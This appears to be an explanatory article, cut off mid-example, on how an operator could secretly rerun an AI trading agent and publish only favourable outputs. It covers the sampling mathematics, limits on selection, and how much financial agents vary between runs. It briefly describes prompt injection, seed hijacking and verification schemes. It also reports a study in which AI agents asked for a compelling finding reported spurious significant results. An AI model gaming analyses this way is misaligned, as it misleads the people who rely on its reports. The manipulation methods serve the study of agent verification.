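# Probabilistic Host Manipulation: How an AI Agent's Operator Could Select Favourable Outputs

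## What is output selection by an agent's operator?

Output selection means running an AI agent several times on the same decision, in private, and releasing only the result one prefers. An agent here is a language model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its decisions. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so two runs on the same input can lead to different decisions, and whoever controls the runs can choose between them.

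Suppose an investment fund tells its depositors that "the AI decides" what the fund buys and sells. Every Monday, the person who runs the fund's server gives the agent the latest prices and the fund's standing instructions. One Monday, this person already wants the fund to sell a certain token, perhaps because of a private bet against it, so they run the agent ten times. Eight answers recommend holding, one recommends buying more, and one, the seventh, recommends selling. The fund publishes the seventh. The model wrote that answer from the real prices and instructions, and nobody altered it, but the depositors never hear of the other nine.

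The case has three parties. The operator (security papers usually write "host") controls the machine and the code on which the agent runs. The model provider runs the language model itself. The relying party is anyone who trusts the agent's decisions, here the depositors. The operator and provider are often separate companies. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that many deployed agents send their requests to another company's model through an API (an interface for requests from software) and run only fairly light connecting code of their own. The operator is then a customer of the provider, and it can pay to send the same request ten times without arousing suspicion. Some operators instead run a downloadable model on their own hardware, which makes them the provider too and gives them control of the random choices.

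The relying party sees very little of this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving model outputs cryptographically, starts with a direct customer, who receives only text and cannot tell which model wrote it or how the server made its random choices. A depositor is further removed from the server, and gets even the text from the operator.

### How a language model draws its answer

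A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which for a model such as Qwen2.5-32B means about 152,000 scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard form:

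$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. At a temperature near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures shift more of it to the other tokens.

In an invented example, the fund's agent is about to generate the token that gives its verdict. Only three tokens have scores that matter, with "hold" at 2, "buy" at 1 and "sell" at 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

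| Verdict | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| buy | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| sell | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The sampler now has to pick one token. In inverse-probability sampling it lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "hold" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "buy" the stretch from there to 0.910, and "sell" the rest. The sampler draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and takes the token on whose stretch it falls. A draw of 0.42 gives "hold", 0.78 gives "buy" and 0.95 gives "sell". An operator who wants a sale is waiting for a draw above 0.910. (Some serving software uses a different method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to every score and takes the largest total. The resulting probabilities are the same.)

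The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next position. A real agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and early tokens affect later ones. If the opening sentence is about risk, "sell" may score higher at the end than if it had been about momentum. The overall chance of a sale is therefore a sum over a huge number of possible texts, which no single softmax can provide. The operator doesn't need to calculate it, because they can run the agent and see what it decides.

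Computers usually derive the draws from a starting number, called the seed. In Rinberg and colleagues' version, the sampler computes $u$ from the seed and the token's position, so the same seed and probabilities always give the same token at a given position. In principle, an operator could therefore choose a reply by choosing the seed.

On real hardware, the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the scores, and on a busy server that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for exactly repeatable inference (running a trained model), lists this rounding, along with the scheduling and batching of work on graphics processors, as reasons why identical queries can get different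 replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. So an operator who promises to run the agent at temperature zero may still have several answers to choose from.

### Open and secret selection

Drawing several samples is common and often improves the result. *FormalEvolve* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a computer can check, gives its automated prover 64 attempts per problem and reports how often at least one succeeds. Readers know the number of attempts, and a proof checker decides what counts as success. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer while another challenges it, over several attempts. If no attempt ends in acceptance without a revision, the system takes a majority vote over all the final answers. The rule for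 combining the attempts is set before any answers are generated, and no answer is discarded because somebody disliked it.

The fund could work the same way, by announcing that it runs the agent ten times, follows the majority decision and publishes all ten texts. Under that rule, it would have held the token that Monday.

Operators can also be open about selecting outputs by hand. Truth Terminal is an AI persona that posts on the social network X. In October 2024, its holdings of a cryptocurrency that traders had launched in response to its posts rose to more than a million dollars. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Truth Terminal's developer describes selecting branches among the model's possible continuations and steering towards the novel ones. Some buyers of the coin may not have known this, but anyone who reads the interview can take his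 selection into account.

The fund's depositors accept the agent's decisions partly because they believe that no person with interests of their own is making them. By secretly choosing among ten runs, the operator brings their own interests into the decision while still presenting it as the agent's. Running the agent ten times is harmless in itself, but it is wrong to select an output secretly and claim that the agent decided autonomously.

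### Neighbouring kinds of interference

The crudest alternative to selection is forgery, in which the operator writes "sell" and posts it under the agent's name. Observers cannot tell whether a human is making the decisions, which Nous Research calls the "mechanical turk problem" in a post about an agent that holds its own account passwords inside secure hardware. Evidence that ties each decision to a real model reply would expose a forgery, but not the fund's seventh answer, because the model did produce that answer.

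It would also pass a check for a swapped model, because the fund's operator used the declared model every time. Such a check is meant to catch somebody, often the provider, serving a cheaper or more heavily compressed model under the advertised name. This is a practical problem, since Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' versions of the Kimi K2 model were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on coarse measures of how they called external tools.

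Changing the prompt is a more borderline case. If the operator adds "prefer to sell" to the instructions, the agent genuinely produces the answer from an input that the fund never declared, and comparing the actual input with the declared one reveals the change. But if the declaration says only "current prices" without specifying the minute, the operator can fetch prices at 9:01, 9:02 and 9:03, run the agent on each set, and keep the output it prefers. Each of those inputs fits the declaration, so this is also output selection, with the variation coming from the input instead of the seed.

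In prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) attributes this weakness to the blurred boundary between data and instructions. The operator is usually among the victims, and research on agent security often assumes the operator's side is trustworthy. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), for example, counts the hardware, the host operating system and the inference infrastructure among its trusted components. That assumption is sensible for someone protecting their own agent from strangers, but it excludes the fund's case, where every input is clean and the operator is the only adversary.

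### Names in the literature

"Probabilistic host manipulation" is a descriptive label for these practices, in which the host exploits the model's randomness. The technical papers mostly use other terms, some of which depend on three ideas from cryptography.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to hidden data. For example, the fund could publish the hash of its instructions today and the instructions next month, and anyone could check that they had not changed. A nonce is a number used only once to make a message or a run unique. It needs to be long and random when it protects a short secret. Without a nonce, anyone could work out that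 a hash stands for "sell" by hashing the three possible verdicts and comparing. *AEX* (2026) points out this danger for guessable requests to model APIs.

*Cherry-picking* is the plainest name for output selection by an operator. Grigor and colleagues list it among the host's powers in their VET framework for authenticating agents. The term also covers selecting inputs. *ZK-SR117* (2026) presents a design that lets a bank prove its fair-lending figures to a regulator. In that setting, a bank cherry-picks by choosing which records enter the calculation, then does the arithmetic correctly.

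*Attestable Audit* (2026) uses the term *selective disclosure* to describe how a software developer could run many audits and show only the favourable certificates, each of them valid. That sense fits the fund well. Privacy engineers use the term for the benign practice of revealing part of a record while hiding the rest, and Grigor and colleagues use it that way for keeping passwords and private prompts out of a proof.

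*Grinding* means repeating a random draw until it gives the result one wants. Rinberg and colleagues worry that a corrupted server could grind seeds by restarting until it gets a favourable draw. Their scheme has to assume that this doesn't happen, with limits on retries that an auditor can check. Solberg describes a variant in which the seed depends on a nonce from the customer, and the server refuses requests until a nonce produces a favourable seed. In work on proof systems, grinding often means retrying to hide an error. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prover who has falsified a step of a computation and keeps changing its commitment until a random spot check misses the fault. If the spot check depends only on what the prover has committed, hiding one bad step in a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.019 attempts on average, so the first try nearly always works. The fund's operator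 also retries until it gets the result it wants, but it has no fault to hide.

### A genuine run and the only run

Evidence that an output came from a genuine run of the declared agent is easy to mistake for evidence that it came from the only run. A genuine run leaves traces, such as an input, a seed, the model's internal values and a reply from the provider's server. With enough effort, somebody can turn those traces into a proof and attach it to the output. To show that it was the only run, somebody has to show that no other runs took place. If an operator runs the agent ten times, keeps the seventh answer and deletes the other nine, the seventh has the same text, seed and valid proof as it would have had if the operator had run the agent only once.

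Karvonen and colleagues make a related distinction about evidence from a single run. Some checking methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which the verifier recomputes from the text. A match shows that the model could have processed that text, a property Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability. It does not show that the model's own sampling produced the text, since a dishonest provider could write anything and compute the fingerprint afterwards. They call this stronger property generation authenticity. The seventh answer fully meets this standard, even though the depositors were cheated.

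The depositors could accept extra runs as long as the operator had no choice about which run counted. If something outside the operator's control had fixed the input and seed for that Monday's trade before any answer existed, nine further runs could not have changed the published decision. The operator could still have used them to learn, for example, how close the agent had come to selling.

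## How much control does repeated sampling give the operator?

The fund's operator got one sale out of ten runs. Whether that required luck depends on the probability $p$ that a single run on that Monday's input ends in a favourable output. A favourable output is any output the operator wants, and usually many different texts qualify. Here, any answer that ended in "sell" would have qualified, whatever reasoning came before it.

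A run fails to produce a favourable output with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, which leaves

$$P(\text{at least one favourable output}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent sells in 10% of its runs, an operator who runs it ten times will get at least one sale with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

The operator could also keep going until a sale appears, which takes $E$ runs on average. They always make the first run, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and they are back where they started, so $E = 1+(1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$. An operator with a deadline may care more about how many runs make success nearly certain, which they can find by solving the first formula for $n$.

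| Chance per run | Average runs to first success | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When $p$ is small, the operator needs about $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of at least one sale. The operator rarely knows $p$ in advance but can estimate it from the runs. If 299 runs produce no sale, $p$ is probably below 1%, and the operator may decide to give up.

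It is reasonable to assume that runs are independent when each uses a fresh seed. The assumption is less reasonable at temperature zero, where outputs vary only because of rounding and server load, and runs made close together may share the same conditions.

### What selection cannot do

Take any set of outputs $A$, and let $P(A)$ be the probability that a single run lands in it. However the operator chooses among $n$ runs,

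$$P(\text{released output is in } A) \le n\,P(A)$$

The operator can release an output from $A$ only if at least one of the $n$ runs produces an output in $A$. Each run does so with probability $P(A)$, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability of releasing an output from $A$ is therefore at most $nP(A)$. This holds for any selection rule, including one the operator makes up after reading all the outputs, and the runs don't need to be independent.

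The limit is nearly exact for rare outputs but loose for common ones. If the agent makes some decision in one of every thousand runs on average, ten runs raise the chance of seeing it at least once to 0.996%, compared with a limit of 1%. At $p=0.1$, ten runs raise the chance to 65%, but the limit is 100%.

The same factor appears in information theory. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, between the best of $n$ outputs and a single output. At order $\alpha$ the bound is

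$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two sets of probabilities, and the bound approaches $\ln n$. So the largest ratio is at most $n$.

Selection can therefore make an output more likely only if the model already has some chance of producing it, because $n$ times zero is still zero. Some samplers do make certain tokens impossible. In Solberg's integer version of inference, the sampler gives the top token a weight of 4,096 and rounds every other token's weight to a whole number. A token with less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability gets a weight of zero, so no seed can produce it at that position. At temperature 1, this happens to tokens whose score is about nine or more below the highest. Such a token may still appear in another run, because a different opening to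 the text might raise its score.

The limit gives more protection against decisions the agent would rarely make without interference. If the agent would make a ruinous decision once in a million runs, an operator with a hundred hidden runs can raise the probability to at most one in ten thousand. If the agent would make that decision once in twenty runs, a hundred hidden runs will produce it at least once with probability 99.4%.

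### When the preference is a matter of degree

An operator who wants to maximise something, such as the size of the purchase the agent recommends, can generate $n$ outputs and keep the one that scores highest on their own scale. Developers who do this openly call it best-of-$n$ sampling, and its mathematics is well studied.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that a best-of-$n$ output beats a fresh one with probability at most $n/(n+1)$. If the operator has $n$ outputs and one more is drawn, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the best, so the operator holds the best one with probability $n/(n+1)$. Ties lower this probability. The limit is 91% for ten runs and 99% for a hundred.

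The size of the advantage depends on how widely the outputs vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can calculate how many standard deviations above the mean the best run will score on average.

| Runs | Average score of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose the percentage of the fund that the agent recommends putting into a token follows a bell curve, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest recommendation in ten runs would average about 26%, and the highest in a hundred about 30%, so the extra ninety runs add only about four points. Real recommendations may not follow a bell curve. If the agent only answers 10%, 20% or 30%, for example, no number of runs will get the operator past 30%.

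A more general measure compares the whole distribution of released outputs with the model's own. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a single run gives output $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ the probability that the operator releases $y$ after choosing the best of $n$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over released outputs, of the logarithm of their ratio. Beirami and colleagues prove that

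$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The right-hand side follows from giving each output a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), such that a single run is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ runs ranks below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the best run's rank is $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over that density gives $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.40 for ten runs and 3.62 for a hundred.

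Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and an operator who prefers 1. The best of $n$ is 1 with probability $1-2^{-n}$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the runs almost never produce the same text twice, as with long free-form answers, but it can badly overstate the shift when only a three-way verdict matters.

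### Agents that take several steps

Many agents search, read, calculate and place orders in separate steps. Suppose the operator needs a favourable output at each of ten steps, and each step has an even chance of producing one. A complete run succeeds with probability $1/2^{10}$, so the operator needs 1,024 complete runs on average. But the operator can also pause the agent after each step and redraw that step until the output is favourable. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole task takes twenty.

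| Favourable steps needed | Average draws, choosing at each step | Average number of whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

If a run has $k$ steps that each succeed with probability $q$, an operator who redraws whole runs needs $1/q^k$ runs on average to get one in which every step succeeds. With ten steps and $q = 1/2$, that is 1,024 runs, or 10,240 step draws. Abandoning each run at its first failure cuts this to 2,046 draws, but the total still roughly doubles with every extra step. Keeping the successful steps and redrawing only what follows saves much more, because it takes only $k/q$ draws on average, or 20 in this example.

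This doesn't contradict the factor-$n$ limit, in which $n$ is the number of complete runs. An operator who picks among $n$ candidates at each of $k$ steps in effect chooses among $n^k$ possible paths. Beirami and colleagues analyse the same procedure for blocks of text and find that their bound on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. In the ten-step example, drawing four candidates per step generates 40 steps and gives the desired path with probability 52%, while 40 complete runs generate 400 steps and succeed with probability 4%.

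These figures assume that the operator recognises a favourable step on sight, which work on improving agents suggests is often hard. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, trained a second model, a critic, to predict which actions would lead an agent to repair a software fault. On 50 problems, the agent alone solved 22.8%. Choosing each action by the critic's score raised this to 32.4%, choosing among ten complete runs raised it to 37.6%, and doing both raised it to 44.1%. Choosing among complete runs probably worked better than choosing each action because a finished repair is easier to judge than a half-finished one.

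Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, used an ordinary language model to pick each action. On 89 tasks carried out in a computer terminal, choosing among eight candidates raised one agent's success rate from 47.5% to 55.2%. A stronger agent went from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and did slightly worse with eight. Across the settings they tried, the method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary run. A motivated operator could afford that, but the gains are much smaller than the even-odds example would suggest. The fund's operator would have a similar difficulty, because they can see at once whether a verdict is "sell" but would have to guess whether an opening paragraph about momentum makes that verdict more likely.

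### Steps with outside effects

Discarding a run does not undo what the agent did during it. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents, points out that they issue refunds, submit trades and delete files. An operator who dislikes the outcome cannot simply start again from the same position. Zainullina and colleagues call such environments non-serializable, meaning that nobody can save their state and restore it later. Each action changes the environment in place, perhaps permanently, so the operator cannot go back a step, copy the situation, or try two continuations from the same point.

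Choosing among $n$ whole runs therefore requires $n$ separate copies of everything the agent touches. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that this is practical for an agent working on somebody's own computer, since there is only one. Starting over can't replace copying either. Zainullina and colleagues note that repeating the same actions in the same order in a fresh copy can produce a different state, because the clock, outside systems and process scheduling have changed.

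Step-by-step selection still works despite all this. A proposed action is only text until software carries it out, and the operator controls that software. They can collect eight proposed trades, send only one to the market and delete the rest. But they have to choose before seeing how the world responds. They can test the options against simulated replies first, though how much this helps depends on how accurate the simulation is.

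Outside effects restrain an operator most when the result they care about depends on many responses to the agent's actions that the operator cannot predict. The fund's agent only reads prices and writes a verdict, so outside effects don't restrain its operator, who can repeat the whole run freely.

### The operator's four freedoms

The operator can select outputs by running the agent again on the same input, choosing the seed, varying an input detail that should not matter, or withholding a result they have already seen. The table compares the effects of these methods when the operator makes $n$ attempts.

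| Freedom | What the operator does | Effect on the chance of a favourable release |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding runs | Repeats the run and keeps one result | At most $n$ times the chance in one run |
| Choosing seeds | Tries seeds and declares the one that worked | At most $n$ times, if the seeds tried are random |
| Varying irrelevant input | Changes a detail that the declared procedure leaves open | At most the sum of the chances for the inputs tried |
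| Withholding or delaying | Sees the result, then decides whether or when to publish | No increase per run, but unfavourable results disappear |

Choosing among seeds is mathematically the same as discarding runs, since each new seed is a new draw. However, the operator can publish the chosen seed, and others can then confirm where the text came from, though not why the operator used that seed. An operator who controls the random number source may not need repeated sampling. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows, with an attack called SeedHijack, that such control can fix a model's outputs without changing its probabilities.

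Varying the input works even when the seed is fixed and the temperature is zero. The operator might fetch the prices at a different minute, reorder the news items or add a blank line. Because $p$ can differ between inputs, trying several can be more effective than repeating one. Suppose the chance of a sale is 5% with the 9:01 prices, 10% with the 9:02 prices and 40% with the 9:03 prices. One run on each gives a 49% chance of at least one sale, compared with 27% for three runs on the 9:02 prices. The factor-$n$ limit still holds, but relative to the most favourable input that the declaration permits. A loose declaration therefore gives the operator more control than one would expect from the single-run chance.

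Withholding results requires no extra runs. Suppose an operator runs the agent once a week, with a 10% chance of a sale each time, and publishes only the sales. The chance of a sale each week is still 10%, but after a year the public record contains about five decisions, all of them sales. Decision slots, which are scheduled occasions on which the agent must produce exactly one decision, would expose the roughly 47 missing results. Without slots, a withheld result looks like a week in which nobody ran the agent.

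The operator can also select outputs more subtly, by delaying them. For example, the operator could see a verdict on Monday, watch events until Thursday and then decide whether to release it. Grigor and colleagues assume that the host can suppress, delay or reorder outputs, and their guarantees apply only to results that eventually arrive.

The operator can also vary both the seed and the price snapshot. Ten seeds on each of three snapshots make thirty attempts, which give a 96% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 10% chance.

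### Why one released output carries no trace

Suppose the operator repeats the run until the agent sells, then publishes that text. A particular sale text $y$ comes out if some number of runs fail and the next one produces $y$. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\pi(y) + (1-p)\,\pi(y) + (1-p)^2\,\pi(y) + \dots = \frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

Now suppose an honest operator runs the agent once and it sells. The probability that the text is $y$, given that it is a sale, is also $\pi(y)/p$. Beirami and colleagues derive this distribution for the general case of repeating until a score passes a threshold. Given a sale, both operators publish each text with the same probability, so nobody can tell them apart by examining the wording or reasoning. The discarded runs did not influence what the model wrote in the published one.

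Grigor and colleagues call an output authentic if it appears in some valid execution trace, which is a record of the agent's steps and tool calls. All ten of the fund's answers would meet this definition.

Selection changes how often sales occur, and a single verdict is weak evidence of that change at best. For example, an observer might know that the agent sells in 10% of its runs, and suspect that the operator wants a sale and makes ten attempts to get one. A sale is 6.5 times as likely if the suspicion is right. If the observer first thought there was a 1% chance of cheating, seeing the sale should raise that to about 6%. By the factor-$n$ limit, no single output from $n$ runs can multiply the odds of cheating by more than $n$. Most depositors know neither $p$ nor what the operator wants, so they can infer even less from one verdict, though a shifted frequency may show over many decisions.

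Selection by degree leaves slightly more evidence, because the released output scores high on the operator's scale. But one in ten honest runs also scores in the top tenth of that scale.

Statisticians have long faced the same problem with research results. A result is conventionally called significant if data at least that extreme would occur at most 5% of the time when there is no real effect. By the same formula as for the fund's sales, an analyst who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise will find at least one significant result 64% of the time, and the published test will look like any other. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Picking the best of about 15 independent tests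 would produce the 54% rate, and picking the best of about 76 would produce the 98% rate.

Gunsilius and colleagues needed more than the reported result to detect this selection. They reset the agent, ran it again on many subsamples of the data, and checked whether it chose the same analysis more often when that analysis looked favourable. In one application, to data on immigration and support for welfare, an agent that had explicitly tried to restrain its own search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method works because the agent does the selecting, and anyone with access can replay the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude selection by human researchers because nobody can reset a person and run them again. The same limit applies to the fund's operator. Depositors could replay the agent a thousand times and learn how often it sells, but they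 would still not know how many answers the operator read that Monday.

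## Why are agents that handle money exposed?

Extra runs cost money, so an operator has a reason to select outputs only when the preferred one is worth more than the runs needed to find it. That is rarely the case for an agent that answers questions about delivery dates. But someone who can influence a trading agent's decision, or just learn it early, can often profit from it.

The operator may already hold a position whose value depends on the agent's decision. Depositors can usually see what the fund owns, but they can't see the operator's private account, so they don't know which decision the operator would prefer at any given time.

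The search also costs little compared with what the operator could gain. In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that whether trading agents earn enough to cover the cost of their own model calls depends mainly on how well their decisions turn into profit. An operator who selects outputs does not need the agent's decisions to be profitable. They profit from the market's reaction to the fund's order, and the market may react whether or not the order was sensible.

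Depositors hand over their money expecting a neutral agent. Grigor and colleagues note that developers present autonomous agents as objective decision-makers in arbitration and portfolio management. People could in principle run a personal assistant on their own machine, but a shared fund has to run on somebody else's server. The sums are already substantial. Lopez Lira's 2025 presentation, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, lists strategies based on language models with 50 million under management.

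An operator can select a favourable output only if the agent can give different answers, so the exposure also depends on how much financial agents' answers vary in practice.

### How much financial agents vary between runs

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement to the fund's case. It gave six commercial models a simple trading job. For each day of 2025, the model received the past 30 days of Bitcoin prices and some standard technical indicators, and answered buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the capital into Bitcoin, and selling took all of it out. Each model traded the whole year five times at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.7, with the same prompt template and settings. The table shows how often the five runs did not all give the same answer.

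| Model | Days with a split, temperature 0 | Days with a split, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.7% | 85.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7% | not given |

With five runs of GPT-5.2, an operator would have had at least two actions to choose from on two days in five. With Gemini 3 Pro they would have had a choice almost every day, even at temperature zero.

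Zhang and colleagues also report average agreement rates, such as 88% for GPT-5.2 at temperature zero. They describe these as agreement between pairs of runs, but that doesn't fit the share of days on which runs split. If even one of five runs differs from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so with splits on 39.9% of days, at most 84% of pairs could have agreed. The rates make more sense as the average share of runs that chose the day's most common action. On that reading, GPT-5.2 runs departed from the most common action about 12% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 runs at temperature 0.7 about 32% of the time.

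These figures may overstate how much a single decision varies. Zhang and colleagues say that one early difference can lead to different decisions later, so by the autumn the models may have been in slightly different situations from run to run. A split also doesn't mean that the operator's preferred action was among the answers. Most of the models held on at least three days in four, and on a given day the runs might have split between holding and buying when the operator wanted to sell.

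TradingAgents is a more elaborate system in which language models play analysts, researchers, a trader, a risk manager and a fund manager, who discuss each trade. *Reproducibility in the TradingAgents Framework*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a reproducibility study, describes repeated runs with GPT-4o and Qwen3:30B, trading Google shares from May to July 2025. The experimenters varied the temperature, the seed and two settings that restrict which tokens the sampler may pick. At temperature 1, the average return was 18.1% with Qwen and 15.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 19.1% from simply holding the shares. The standard deviation was 9.0 percentage points with Qwen and 9.4 with GPT-4o.

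The study also measured the entropy of the daily trading signals, which is zero when every run gives the same signal and rises as the signals spread out. It was 1.10 for Qwen and 0.76 for GPT-4o. If those numbers are in bits, the usual unit, a model that gave one signal 78% of the time and another 22% of the time would have an entropy of 0.76. Lowering the temperature and fixing the seed reduced the variation, but the runs became identical only when the experimenters also restricted the sampler.

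Newer models are more consistent on a related task. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents examine each sample of simulated market returns three times and reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Three models, which the paper calls Opus, Sol and Terra, reached the same conclusion all three times on 70% to 85% of samples. Any two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached the same conclusion all three times on only 45% of samples of pure noise and 15% of samples with a faint real pattern. Three coin flips match 25% of the time, so its conclusions on the second group were about as repeatable as chance. However, each group had only 20 samples.

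The largest set of repeated runs covers office work in finance rather than trades. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks with 50 cases each. In one, the agent looks into a suspicious transaction and decides whether to dismiss it, escalate it or investigate further. In the other, it repairs, quarantines or escalates a faulty data record. The paper's framework, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness, compares both the agent's decisions and the tools it called along the way.

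With Claude Sonnet 4 on the faulty records, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Across the eleven combinations of model and task that involved tools, all runs agreed on the decision in 64% to 100% of cases.

The differences in tool use can matter to an operator even when the verdict is the same. One record contained a negative trade price, and the agent decided to quarantine it in all three runs, but it called the tool that alerts a human only in the first. An operator who didn't want anyone to look at the record could release the second or third run, and a relying party who saw only the verdict wouldn't notice the difference.

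Khatchadourian's figures provide little direct evidence about trading. The study left out an earlier portfolio task because the task's totals and labels were inconsistent. The software also recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in an agent's reply, which may have made some agents look steadier than they were. A steady agent isn't necessarily a good one, either. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), distinguishes between repeating a verdict and following the rule that should have governed it.

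Some trading agents hardly vary in their replies to the same prompt. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran its models at temperature zero on local hardware, with software that stops other requests in the batch from affecting a reply. Identical prompts sent weeks apart got identical replies in over 99.8% of calls. An operator with this setup would gain almost nothing by repeating a run, and would have to change the input or the settings to get a different reply.

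### What agreement rates imply for one decision

These studies mostly report how often runs agree, but an operator cares about $p$, the chance that one run on today's input gives the output they want. If there are two possible answers and one appears with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A 12% disagreement rate therefore corresponds to a $p$ of about 6% for the rarer answer, and a 20% rate to about 11%. Three runs agree with probability $p^3+(1-p)^3$, so Sonnet's 84% agreement rate also corresponds to a $p$ of about 6%. When $p$ is 6%, an operator needs 49 runs for a 95% chance of getting the rarer answer at least once.

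The calculation assumes that every case is equally uncertain, which is unlikely. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents entered machine-learning competitions. The best setup won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won a medal in 77% of them. Its chance was probably close to zero in most competitions and fairly high in a few.

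The fund's Mondays are probably similar. The agent might recommend holding in all of a thousand runs when the news is clear, but selling in a third of them when the evidence is balanced. Even if $p$ averages 6% across the year, there would then be weeks in which the operator needs only a handful of runs, and the operator can find those weeks by trying.

To measure $p$ properly for a trading agent, somebody would have to freeze the input for one decision, run the agent several hundred times and count each verdict, then repeat this for many decisions. Three or five runs can show that an agent varies, but they can't distinguish a verdict with a 2% chance from one that never occurs. Khatchadourian uses the example of an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of that agent will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the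 time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The fund's operator privately owns $200,000 of a thinly traded token, bought slowly over several weeks. On a typical Monday, the agent recommends buying this token in 5% of runs. When the fund buys, its order and the people who copy it push the price up by about 10%. The operator sells as the price rises, which pushes it back down, so they make only 4% on average, or $8,000. Each run of the agent costs 20 cents.

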